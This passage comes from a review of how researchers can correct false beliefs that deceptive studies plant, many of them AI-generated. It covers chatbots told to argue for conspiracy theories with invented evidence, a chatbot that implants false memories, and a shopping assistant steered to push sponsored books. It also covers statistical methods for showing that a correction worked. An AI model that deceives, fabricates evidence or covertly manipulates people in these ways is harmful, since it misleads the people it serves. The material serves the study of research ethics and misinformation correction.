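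The experiment with 896 people is the best test of specific against standard debriefing, but its specific version combined fact-checks with links. Some participants may have needed only the correct facts, while others may have been persuaded because they could check them. In the childhood-memory study, the live conversation included a full explanation and a correction of the false event. Nobody received the same information in writing, so the study can't show whether the conversation itself made a difference.

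Clayton and colleagues tested the acknowledgement only together with an immediate fact-check. They suggest that one or two parts of their debriefing might work as well as the whole and take less time. To find out what the acknowledgement adds, researchers could give everyone the same fact-check, ask a random half to affirm it, and question both groups again a week later. By then, those who had ticked a box to affirm the fact-check would feel less pressure to answer consistently with it.

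## Can false beliefs planted by AI text and chatbots be corrected afterwards?

A chatbot can correct a false belief that another chatbot has just planted, although researchers have mostly measured the result within minutes. The main evidence comes from four experiments by Costello and colleagues, with 3,996 American adults, on chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories. Their debriefing was more thorough than those in the news experiments because it responded to each person's own conversation.

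### Into a conspiracy theory and out again

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed, at random, to argue for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. Both versions were free to invent evidence, and the ordinary one argued for the theories just as readily.

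People whose chatbot had argued for the theory then went through a debriefing:

1. The researchers told them that the AI had misled them.
2. They answered a comprehension check on this notice.
3. They talked to a second AI, which had the full text of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions. Its opening message had to rebut every incorrect point, and it also had to teach them to think critically about such claims in future. They could reply up to ten times or leave after one message.
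4. They rated their confidence in the theory again.

One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from planes to control people's behaviour. The first chatbot agreed and made up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After the second chatbot explained that the trails are contrails, the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

Most people moved much less. The table shows average changes from the starting level, which was about 55 in the first experiment.

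| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| The same people after the debriefing | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Other people, whose chatbot argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

Costello and colleagues put the fall during the debriefing at 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. (These figures come from a slightly different calculation, so they don't match the table exactly.)

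### How much of the deception did the debriefing undo?

Costello and colleagues conclude that the debriefing "more than undid" the first chatbot's effect, and people did end up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the second chatbot also argued against the theory, and good arguments against a false theory should lower belief even among people who were never misled.

In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against the theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting level, while people who were deceived and then debriefed ended up 5.8 points below theirs. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of the gap between these groups, which was 6.3 points in the first experiment and 9.7 in the second, each with a margin of error of about three points.

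These gaps don't cleanly measure the residual effect. The chatbot that argued against the theory was trying to persuade people and could invent evidence, while the debriefing chatbot had to correct someone else's claims to people who had just learned that an AI had lied to them. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a less persuasive correction. Still, people can end up believing the theory less than they did at the start but more than they would have if nobody had misled them.

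The timing of the final rating also favours the debriefing. Participants gave it immediately after the second chatbot had made its case, when they knew which answer the researchers considered correct. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people in online experiments seldom adjust their answers to suit the researchers' hypothesis, but that evidence is less reassuring here because participants did not have to guess the researchers' view.

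The correction may well last. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But in that work, the AI was not correcting a deception the researchers had just carried out.

The final rating also covered only the theory that the participant had discussed. Before the debriefing, the chatbot's arguments had raised belief in other conspiracy theories too, and nobody measured whether that belief came back down. Nobody measured trust in AI after the debriefing either. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it, so most of the increase came from having the conversation, whichever side the chatbot took. Trust may have dropped sharply once people learned of the deception, perhaps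 below its starting level.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, addresses some of these problems. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, more than GPT-4o had, and the corrections again reversed the effect. The researchers also debriefed people whose chatbot had argued against the theory, and their belief stayed down, which suggests that participants were not simply rejecting whatever the first chatbot had told them.

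Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory after the conversation. Anderson, Lepper and Ross found that writing an explanation for a belief can make it harder to undo, so it is encouraging that the correction worked. But the researchers still debriefed all the misled participants and measured only the main belief, straight afterwards.

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, creates a different problem for debriefing because it often didn't follow its instructions. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average. Telling all of these people that the AI had misled them would have been false, and could have undermined an accurate correction they had already received. Researchers therefore need to base the debriefing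 on what the model wrote rather than on its instructions.

### When every statement is true

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whether it argued for or against the theories. An automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of its claims for the theories as false, down from 22.8% without the instruction. Belief rose by only 4.55 points.

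That average understates how well paltering, or misleading people with true statements, can work. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. If *x* is the average change in the other 85.2%, then

0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

so *x* is about 8 points. Costello and colleagues calculate that when the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie. A few false claims had slipped through, so not all of this effect came from paltering.

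Among the newer models, the share of false claims was also a poor guide to how much of an increase in belief a debriefing has to reverse. When the models argued for a conspiracy theory, a smaller share of Claude's claims were false (40.7%, compared with 88.6% of Gemini's), but Claude raised belief more (by 23.2 points, compared with 16.1).

Paltering is also harder to correct. In the water-filter example, the AI answer truthfully reports that the filter did not pass an inspection in June but omits that the inspector postponed the visit. A debriefing that went through this answer sentence by sentence would confirm that the misleading sentence is true.

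The researchers instead have to correct the conclusion: "You may have concluded that the filter failed. It did not. The inspector postponed the June visit, and the filter passed in July." This wording does not dispute the true statement, so that readers don't start to doubt it.

The filter is an easy case because supplying one missing fact is enough to correct the false belief. A chatbot arguing that chemtrails are real could accurately say that the US military secretly sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in 1950. The debriefing can't retract this because it is true. It has to persuade people that the experiment is not evidence about the trails behind today's airliners, and someone could accept all the added context and remain suspicious.

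Participants may also have drawn different conclusions from the same facts. One reader might decide that the filter is broken and another that the town is hiding something. Before correcting participants, researchers could ask what they concluded to learn what to address, although the question could raise a suspicion that a participant didn't have.

Supplying context may also not be enough. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* confirms that a false claim often still partly influences people after a retraction that offers another explanation.

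Belief also fell considerably after the debriefing in the accurate-arguments experiment, so a chatbot can correct at least some of the effect of paltering. But Costello and colleagues recruited a separate sample for each experiment, and the accurate arguments had raised belief less, so their results can't show whether the effects of paltering are harder to correct than those of lying. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to equally persuasive true or false arguments and then giving everyone the same amount of correction.

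### Disclaimers, warnings and debunking

People usually read AI text without a second chatbot to rebut it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested simpler corrections in two experiments with 1,223 Americans, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. ChatGPT wrote an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. Participants read either this article or a harmless one, then rated how much they agreed with statements about the idea.

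In the first experiment, some people saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the misleading article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer had no detectable effect on their agreement. A passage before the article explaining that AI can be biased and make things up reduced people's trust in AI-generated information, but it had no detectable effect on their agreement either. A participant can evidently leave a study more wary of AI in general and still believe what the AI told them.

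The article was also roughly as persuasive when attributed to a human author as when attributed to ChatGPT. So if a study misleads people about both the author and the facts, revealing the author is unlikely to correct their false beliefs about the facts.

The article in the first experiment was one-sided, which made it hard to debunk, so for the second experiment Spearing and colleagues had ChatGPT fabricate experts, quotes and statistics. One group read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and it summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. Another group read a longer warning about AI before the article, and a third group read both.

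Spearing and colleagues report that only the combination eliminated the article's influence. Their test statistics make it possible to estimate how much influence remained in each group. With groups of equal size, the difference from the control group is roughly proportional to the square root of the *F* statistic. *F* was 37.51 for people who read only the article and 12.05 for those who also read the debunking, so the share that remained after debunking was about

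√(12.05 ÷ 37.51) = 0.57

| Correction | Estimated share of the article's effect that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Warning before the article | 70% |
| Debunking after the article | 57% |
| Both | 24% |

The combination did clearly better than either part alone, but "eliminated" is too strong. The 24% of the effect that remained was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no remaining effect to a little over half of the original. The difference between the warning and the debunking was too small to be reliable.

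As in the conspiracy experiments, the comparison group makes the debunking look more effective than it was. Its members read neither the misleading article nor the criticisms of trickle-down economics. Those criticisms would probably have lowered their agreement too, so the fact that debunked participants matched this group does not prove that the article had stopped influencing them.

The debunking did not name the invented experts or go through the seven misleading arguments one by one. Spearing and colleagues suggest this may be why its effect was modest (0.36 standard deviations). A more detailed version might have worked without the warning, which would suit researchers better because a warning before the article could change the effect they want to measure.

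### Made-up explanations

Danry and colleagues told participants at the end of their study that some of the AI feedback was "simply deceptive". This notice was more like ChatGPT's disclaimer than a debunking, because it didn't identify which of the roughly 20 answers had been deceptive. The researchers do not report asking participants about the statements again, so the study provides good evidence that deceptive explanations mislead people, but no evidence on whether people recover.

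The board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) treated the study as an exempt benign behavioral intervention. In the introductory text they quote, Danry and colleagues told participants that they would be asked about attitudes towards information and AI systems, but did not warn them that the AI might mislead them. The exemption makes sense if false answers about news headlines do not count as deception about the research itself.

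A better debriefing would have to correct the AI's explanations as well as its verdicts. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI said this was true because the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour to publicise its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign. Someone who learns only that the headline is false may still believe the bus tour was real, and may even take it as evidence that the headline was nearly right.

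Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing, on a five-point scale, when they did not logically support the verdict. A debriefing might therefore work better if it showed people why the explanation fails to support the headline. This might be especially useful after paltering, where only the reasoning is wrong. But noticing a flaw unprompted is different from having researchers point it out afterwards, so this approach needs testing.

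Knowing about a subject may not protect people from deception. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were somewhat more likely to be misled by a deceptive explanation. Researchers should therefore give the correction even to people who say they already know the facts.

### False memories from chatbots

Misinformation also seems to plant more false memories when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes in a less interactive form. In the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, people who answered misleading questions in an ordinary survey remembered 21.6% of the false details. The figure was 26.8% when a chatbot with a fixed script asked the same questions, and 36.4% when the chatbot responded to people's answers. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared misleading chatbot conversations with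 misleading summaries in an experiment with 180 people. Both produced false memories, but conversations produced significantly more.

The responsive chatbot could overcome doubts. When one participant said they weren't sure any of the robbers had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

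People in this group kept their false memories for a week and were still more confident in them than the comparison group was in its own. Chan and colleagues describe both sessions in detail but mention no debriefing, and correcting the details before the second session would have ruined the measurement. The result shows how long these memories last when nobody corrects them, but not that they resist correction.

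The comparison group also needed correcting, because their false memories almost doubled over the week even though they had no misleading interview. The first questionnaire may have contributed, because it included questions for everyone about things that had never happened, such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo.

Greenspan and Loftus's experiments on a filmed theft suggest that a debriefing has to name each false detail. This is simple enough for the five details in the chatbot's script, but the chatbot also produced unscripted ones. After one participant agreed that the robbers had come by car, the chatbot added that a camera had probably filmed their vehicle and possibly their faces. A standard list of corrections would mention the car but not the footage, so someone has to read each conversation to find every detail that needs correcting.

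### Should an AI do the correcting?

The best argument for using an AI to do this reading is that it is fast. In the first conspiracy experiment, the chatbot made about 13 checkable claims relevant to the theory in each conversation, and about a quarter of those in favour of it were false. Each misled person was therefore told three or four falsehoods on average, and these differed from person to person. Researchers could hardly write individual rebuttals for hundreds of waiting participants.

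An AI used to debrief participants may make new mistakes. In the first experiment, the same model, with its safeguards removed, both misled participants and debriefed them. When that model argued against a conspiracy theory, 11.8% of its claims were false, although it had permission to lie. Even when Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to be accurate, 4% of its claims against the theories were false. At about 12 claims per conversation, that is roughly one false claim for every two people. The fact-checker was also an AI, so it may have wrongly marked some claims as false, and newer models may do better. But a debriefing with that many false claims is hard to defend, even if the errors are minor.

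An AI may also argue against something true. The fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false, 2% as true, and the rest in between. A debriefing that lowered belief in the true ones would have done harm. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the claims themselves.

The large falls in belief suggest that most participants did not distrust the second AI enough to ignore it, even though the first had lied to them. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. If this also holds for the debriefing, the people whom an AI misleads most are also the easiest for another AI to correct.

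Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether it matters who makes the correction. They had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a webpage. The researchers detected no difference in how well the three corrections worked, although with 40 people per group they could have missed a modest one. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, and at about 4.8 when Dr. Kerry or the webpage corrected it.

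One participant said that Drew's willingness to correct its own statements made the chatbot "appear more honest". This is a reason for a company to let its chatbot correct honest mistakes. In the experiment, however, the researchers had scripted both the false claim and the correction. If the misleading chatbot also debriefs participants in a deceptive study, they may leave with a new false belief about how reliable it is, so researchers have some reason not to use it this way. The researchers should say that they arranged the deception, whoever corrects the facts.

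It is also unclear how much the conversation adds to a good written correction. Costello and colleagues did not test the notice alone or with a fact sheet. Some evidence comes from people whom researchers had not misled. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Believers in conspiracy theories about these events changed their minds more after talking to an AI than control groups that discussed something irrelevant with an AI or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, the conversations had also reduced belief in other conspiracy theories, but only in some of the analyses.

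In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real images with false captions. Some got help from a chatbot that questioned them about the images, while others got a written explanation, links or nothing. At first, the chatbot improved people's ability to tell true from false the most, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, when people no longer had the chatbot, having used it gave them no advantage. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) likewise reports that AI dialogues reduced false beliefs without building lasting skill at spotting misinformation. The debriefing AI's lesson in critical thinking therefore can't replace correcting the specific claims.

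A sensible compromise is for the researchers to write and check the main correction themselves, with links to outside sources, and to use an AI to address whatever else came up in each conversation. The written correction protects participants from the AI's mistakes on the central facts, and they can keep it. The researchers should also check what the AI said in the debriefing and contact anyone it misinformed, so they need a way to reach participants after they leave.

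## How can a study show that its correction worked?

To show that a debriefing worked, researchers first have to decide what participants should believe afterward. The standard could be what participants believed before the study, what they would believe if nobody had misled them, or the truth. The same result can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### What counts as success?

The easiest standard to check is whether each person's belief returns to its starting point, because researchers only have to ask the same people before the deception and after the debriefing. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) used this standard in a new version of the firefighter experiment. The 366 participants read an invented study suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and then learned that it was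 made up. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no relationship, their average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55 and fell only to 5.10 after the retraction.

Participants then received one of three further corrections or an unrelated questionnaire. Siebert and Siebert analysed the 251 people whose opinions had stayed at least 0.2 points above their starting point after the retraction.

| What participants did after the retraction | People | Final distance above their starting point |
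|---|---|---|
| Filled in an unrelated questionnaire | 65 | 1.19 |
| Wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view | 61 | 0.78 |
| Read a warning about belief perseverance | 65 | 0.76 |
| Read three arguments for the opposite view | 60 | −0.12 |

Reading the three arguments brought people almost exactly back to where they had started, but this does not show that the fake study had stopped influencing them. The study and the arguments supported opposite sides, so their effects may have cancelled out. People who read only the arguments might have ended up well below 4, but the experiment had no such group.

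People's beliefs can also change during a study for other reasons. In the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, false memories nearly doubled over a week among people who'd had no misleading interview. If misled participants had shown the same rise after a debriefing, researchers who compared them with their own starting point would have attributed the whole rise to the deception.

A control group that never sees the deceptive text solves both problems, as long as its members receive the same facts as everyone else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference that remains after the debriefing comes from the deception or chance.

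Researchers can judge a correction against the truth only when they know the truth, so they can't use this standard in the firefighter example or for any filter in an invented town. The standard can also be too demanding, because participants may have held false beliefs before the study. It is good if a debriefing corrects those beliefs too, but researchers aren't obliged to correct every one.

The standards gave different results in the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues. The debriefing succeeded when measured against participants' own baseline, and it moved most of them towards the truth. But participants still believed the theories more than people who had heard only the case against them.

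A debriefing has overcorrected if it leaves participants' belief lower than that of a control group with the same information. A fall below participants' own starting point does not always mean overcorrection, because the debriefing may have taught them the true facts.

The never-exposed control is therefore the best main standard, but the other two are still useful. A person's own baseline can help identify who needs more help, and comparing beliefs with the truth shows whether a change is an improvement.

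### Building the experiment

In the water-filter study, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. The harmless answer in the table is about something other than the filter.

| Group | What happens, in order |
|---|---|
| Uninformed control | Harmless answer, questions, facts about the filter |
| Informed control | Harmless answer, facts about the filter, questions |
| Misled group | False answer, questions, debriefing |
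| Debriefed group | False answer, debriefing, questions |

Clayton and colleagues used this design without the informed control. Each comparison tells the researchers something different:

- The misled group minus the uninformed control gives the effect of the deception. If this is close to zero, the debriefing had nothing to undo, and the study can't show that it works.
- The debriefed group minus the informed control gives the residual effect.
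- The debriefed group minus the uninformed control shows whether people leave the study more or less misinformed than if they had never joined it.

Researchers should judge a debriefing by how much of the misinformation's effect remains, as well as by how far belief falls. In a study reported in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation equally, but some of the negative misinformation's effect remained because it had changed attitudes more initially.

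If the deception takes place in a chat, the control groups should chat too. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effects of using a chatbot for effects of the deception. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs, the control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Costello and colleagues left out this group because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about something unrelated. That is a fair reason not to measure the uninformed control again, but the earlier results don't replace a group that learns the facts without first hearing the falsehoods.

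With this design, researchers can correct every participant before they leave. The misled group stays misled only for the few minutes it takes to answer the questions. Both control groups also learn the facts, although they have no false answer to unlearn.

Researchers can question everyone again after a week or more. By then, half the participants have read the false answer and a debriefing, and the other half have learned the facts without reading the false answer. Any difference in belief between the two groups is the effect of the false answer that remains after the debriefing. This comparison doesn't show how much of the false belief would have faded without a correction, but researchers don't need to know that to show that participants have recovered.

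Greene and Murphy also corrected everyone, then compared each person's ratings of the invented stories they had seen with their ratings of those they had not yet seen. This needs fewer people, because each participant is their own control. However, any general suspicion caused by the debriefing lowers both sets of ratings and largely cancels out, so detecting it requires a separate group that has read no invented stories.

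### Which questions to ask

A study needs to have participants rate the false claim, but the rating alone can't show that the correction worked, because people can reject a claim and still reason from it. Experiments on the continued influence effect therefore rely on inference questions, which people can answer without mentioning the claim. Connor Desai and Reimers give an example from the warehouse fire story: "what could have caused the explosions?"

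In the filter study, researchers could tell participants that several families on one street have stomach trouble and ask what might explain it. They would then compare how often the debriefed group and the informed control blame the filter. Some people in the control group will blame it too, since a water filter is a reasonable thing to suspect.

Researchers can also test whether a correction changes what people do. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search engine or an AI shopping assistant. In some groups, the assistant had instructions to push randomly chosen "sponsored" books. Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

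The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the AI had pushed sponsored books. It fell by 1.2 points, a change too small to be reliable, where a search engine had only listed sponsored books near the top. Only 30% to 39% of people had initially kept their book, so a 5-point drop means that about one in seven of them changed their minds.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. Those choices involved real money, so they are more convincing evidence than a rating, but they don't show that the AI's influence survived the debriefing. People may have liked their book. The offer of a dollar tested whether they wanted the book at all. An offer to swap it for any other book in the catalogue would have better tested whether the AI had steered them to the wrong one.

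A study can detect blanket distrust only if it also asks about true claims. Suppose that people accept 70% of the true statements in a survey and 30% of the false ones before a debriefing, and 50% and 15% afterwards. Results for the false statements alone would make the debriefing look successful, but belief in the true ones has also fallen.

A measure called d′ ("d prime") separates better judgement from general suspicion. Researchers convert both acceptance rates into standard deviations on a normal curve and subtract the rate for false statements from the rate for true ones:

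before: 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.04

after: 0 − (−1.04) = 1.04

These people have become more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. Greene and Murphy used d′ to measure how well people's memories distinguished true news from invented news, and found no overall change between the first survey and the follow-up a week later. Researchers should also report belief in the true statements separately, because d′ alone would not show the fall from 70% to 50%.

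### Why "no significant difference" proves nothing

If the debriefed group and the informed control do not differ significantly, the debriefing may have worked, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was not significant.

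Some researchers have treated a non-significant result as evidence that a debriefing worked. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* used doctored videos to make people believe they had performed actions they hadn't. After a debriefing, the 20 participants' belief in the fake actions was not significantly stronger than their belief in other actions they had not performed (p = 0.68), and the researchers wrote that the debriefing "appeared to undo" the effect on belief. But with only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval still includes a remaining false belief of up to about 0.37 standard deviations. If non-significance counted as success, researchers could make even an ineffective debriefing look successful by testing it on very few people.

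An equivalence test can show that a residual effect is smaller than some margin, though no study can show that it is exactly zero. Researchers choose the margin before they collect data, for example 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a residual effect of 3 points or more and the other to rule out an overcorrection of 3 points or more. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and 3.

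The table shows three possible results. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance.

| Difference from the control | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | No | No |
| 1 point | 1 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | Yes |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

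A study with a standard error of 2 would be inconclusive here, though many researchers would report its result as "no effect". A standard error of 0.5 would be small enough to show that the deception still had an effect after the correction, and that this effect was smaller than the margin.

Siebert and Siebert ran an equivalence test on the people who had read three arguments for the opposite view. These people's final opinions did not differ significantly from their starting point (p = 0.39), but the test did not establish equivalence. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.35 points below the starting point to 0.11 above it, which extends past the margin of 0.2. Siebert and Siebert take the fact that the interval contains zero as a sign that the technique could eliminate the bias, but it only means that the difference was not significant.

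The technique failed because the interval rules out a remaining false belief of 0.2 points but not an overcorrection of that size. It would have passed the one-sided version of the test that Lakens describes, which is enough if researchers have good reason to think that overcorrection is impossible or harmless. They don't have good reason to think so when a study uses one-sided arguments against a claim that might be true.

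### How many people does the test need?

Suppose ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 and the margin is 3 points. The ratings of invented news in Greene and Murphy's study had standard deviations of 22 to 24, so 25 is realistic. If the debriefing really leaves no residual effect, the number of people needed in each of the two groups is

*n* = 2 × 25² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,190

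The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 1.282 comes from giving each of the two tests a 90% chance of success. Each test then has a 10% chance of failing, so the chance that both succeed is 80%.

Researchers can nearly halve the number of people they need by also asking about the belief before the study. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the earlier answers account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the later ones. That leaves 51% as noise, so about 610 people per group are enough. This reduction does not apply if 25 is already the standard deviation of the change in belief, as it was among people without warning flags in the chatbot experiment by Smith and colleagues.

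Asking beforehand may also reveal what the study is about. Smith and colleagues reduced this risk by having people rate eight statements at the start, only one of which became the topic of the conversation.

The misled group and the uninformed control group can be much smaller, because the deception usually has a larger effect before debriefing than after it. With about 60 people in each group, a study would have a 90% chance of detecting a 15-point effect.

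The number of participants required rises steeply as the margin shrinks. Without a baseline question, a study needs about 430 people per group for a margin of 5 points and about 4,760 for a margin of 1.5 points. A small residual effect also makes the test harder to pass. If the debriefing leaves 1 point of false belief, a study with 1,190 people per group has only about a 61% chance of showing that the residual effect is within 3 points.

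### Who decides how much false belief is acceptable?

Researchers can't derive the margin from statistics alone. Lakens suggests that psychologists without a better basis can use the smallest effect their study has enough people to detect. This makes sense for deciding whether a phenomenon is worth studying, but not for judging a debriefing. With 100 people per group, it gives a margin of 0.414 standard deviations, or about 10 points on our scale. A team could then declare its correction successful with nearly 10 points of false belief remaining, and a team that recruited fewer people would get an even wider margin.

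Setting the margin at a conventional "small" effect is stricter but no less arbitrary. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found no substantive basis for a margin and used 0.1 standard deviations, which would be 2.5 points here.

Medical researchers sometimes ask patients what the smallest difference that matters is. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of people rating their lower back pain on a 100-millimetre line, where the smallest difference that matters is 9 millimetres because that is the point at which patients say they feel "slightly better". Researchers could set a margin for debriefing in a similar way, by finding out how much more likely a filter failure has to seem before people start buying bottled water. The margin would depend on the claim, because a three-point change that hardly matters when it is extra doubt about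 a filter in an invented town might matter when it is extra confidence in a dangerous dose of medicine.

Researchers benefit from a generous margin because it makes their study cheaper and their debriefing more likely to pass. It would therefore be better for the ethics board to approve the margin, ideally after hearing from people like the participants, and for the researchers to register it publicly before they collect data. They should still report the confidence interval so that readers who prefer a stricter margin can apply it.

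The margin also has to be small compared with the effect of the deception. When Costello and colleagues restricted their chatbot to accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.55 points. A debriefing could leave 3 of those points, about two-thirds of the effect, and still meet a 3-point margin. If a deception raised belief by only 2 points, participants would be within that margin without any debriefing.

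### The people an average hides

The average residual effect can be small even when some people have not recovered. Suppose the false answer raised everyone's belief by 30 points, and the debriefing fully corrected 95% of people and did nothing for the rest. The average residual effect would be 1.5 points, well within the margin. But in a group of 1,190, about 60 people would leave as misinformed as if there had been no debriefing.

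Researchers can identify participants who still believe a false claim to some degree and correct them again before they leave. They might set a threshold, such as a belief rating above 20, and give anyone above it a second correction. This correction should add something new. For example, the researchers could ask why the person still doubts the first correction and offer evidence from an independent source. They should take the study's main measurement before the second correction, or they will be testing both corrections at once.

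Comparing people's ratings with their own first answers is a less reliable way to find those who need more help, because individual ratings are noisy. With a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.7 between ratings, about 30% of people whose belief hadn't changed would still give a final rating more than 10 points above their first. That error rate is tolerable when the comparison is used only to decide who gets extra help, because an unnecessary correction takes a participant only a minute. But it would be a mistake to report that the debriefing had failed for 30% of people. Siebert and Siebert's threshold of 0.2 points is only about 3% of their scale, so some of the 251 people they counted as still biased may have crossed it by chance, although they reduced the noise by combining several questions.

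The same noise can make a second correction look more effective than it is. Some people exceed the threshold partly by chance, so their next rating will tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose the people above the threshold average 40 points higher than the rest of their group. If the correlation between the two ratings is 0.7, researchers could expect them to average only about 28 points higher when asked again, even without another correction. Researchers could mistake that 12-point drop for an effect of the second correction.

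To avoid this, researchers can randomly choose half of these people to receive the second correction before they answer again, and give it to the other half straight afterwards. The difference between the two halves' answers shows the correction's effect. Siebert and Siebert had a similar comparison group, who filled in an unrelated questionnaire. Their average opinion barely moved (5.27 before and 5.25 after), so regression to the mean can't explain the improvement in the other groups.

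Some people will not change their minds even after a second correction, as Greene and Murphy found with the story about the contact-tracing app. Researchers can tell people the truth and give them good evidence, but they can't insist on agreement. They should report how many people they failed to convince.

### Answers meant to please the researchers

After a debriefing, some people may give the answer they know the researchers want without believing it. Costello and colleagues argue that a wish to please did not drive their main results. Chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories raised people's belief in those theories but had little effect on what people were willing to post, whereas a wish to please should have affected both. The argument is reasonable for the first conversation, but not for ratings after the debriefing.

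The informed control removes part of the problem, because both groups have just read the researchers' version of the facts and may feel the same pressure to repeat it. But only the debriefed group has heard the researchers admit to a deception, and its members may feel they have to show that they understood the correction.

Researchers can make it harder for participants to answer just to please them. Siebert and Siebert drew different questions at random from a larger set each time they measured opinions, so that participants could not simply repeat or adjust an earlier answer. Inference questions also help because they make the desired answer less obvious, as do choices with real money, because participants can then lose money by answering to please.

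A follow-up would be more convincing if participants did not connect it with the original study. Greene and Murphy acknowledge that their participants could easily make that connection. But presenting the follow-up as an unrelated survey would be another deception, which would need its own justification and debriefing. It would be more honest to tell participants at the start that further surveys on various subjects may follow, and to place the question about the filter among many others.

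### People the debriefing never reaches

A debriefing can't correct people who don't read it. In *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson (2012) measured how many participants read theirs. They had misled 11,943 students at four New Zealand universities about a study of drinking. Some students thought they were only filling in surveys, while others thought they were in one of the two arms of a trial of alcohol education. In fact, everyone received the same information about alcohol. The researchers wanted to know whether the kind of study people thought they were in made them drink less, or say they did.

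Afterwards, all the students received an email about the study. A random half received the debriefing in the email itself, and the others received a link to it on a website. Only 24.2% of those sent the link opened the page, and those who did kept it open for a median of 36 seconds.

The link's one advantage was that students who received it were about twice as likely to go on to a summary of the results (8.7% compared with 4.1%). McCambridge and colleagues thought this might matter because people with concerns about a deception would probably look for more information. But students who read the debriefing in the email may already have learned all they wanted to know. The researchers could not measure how many students read the email, so the trial doesn't show that it reached more people than the link did. Putting the full text in the email is still the safer choice, because anyone who opens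 the email sees at least some of the debriefing, while three-quarters of the students with the link saw none.

A debriefing that works well on its readers can still leave most of the average effect in place if few people read it. Suppose a false answer raises belief by 30 points, and a debriefing removes 90% of that increase in everyone who reads it. If 24.2% of people read it, the average effect falls only to about 23.5 points. Researchers should therefore judge a debriefing by its effect on everyone they misled, including those who never opened it.

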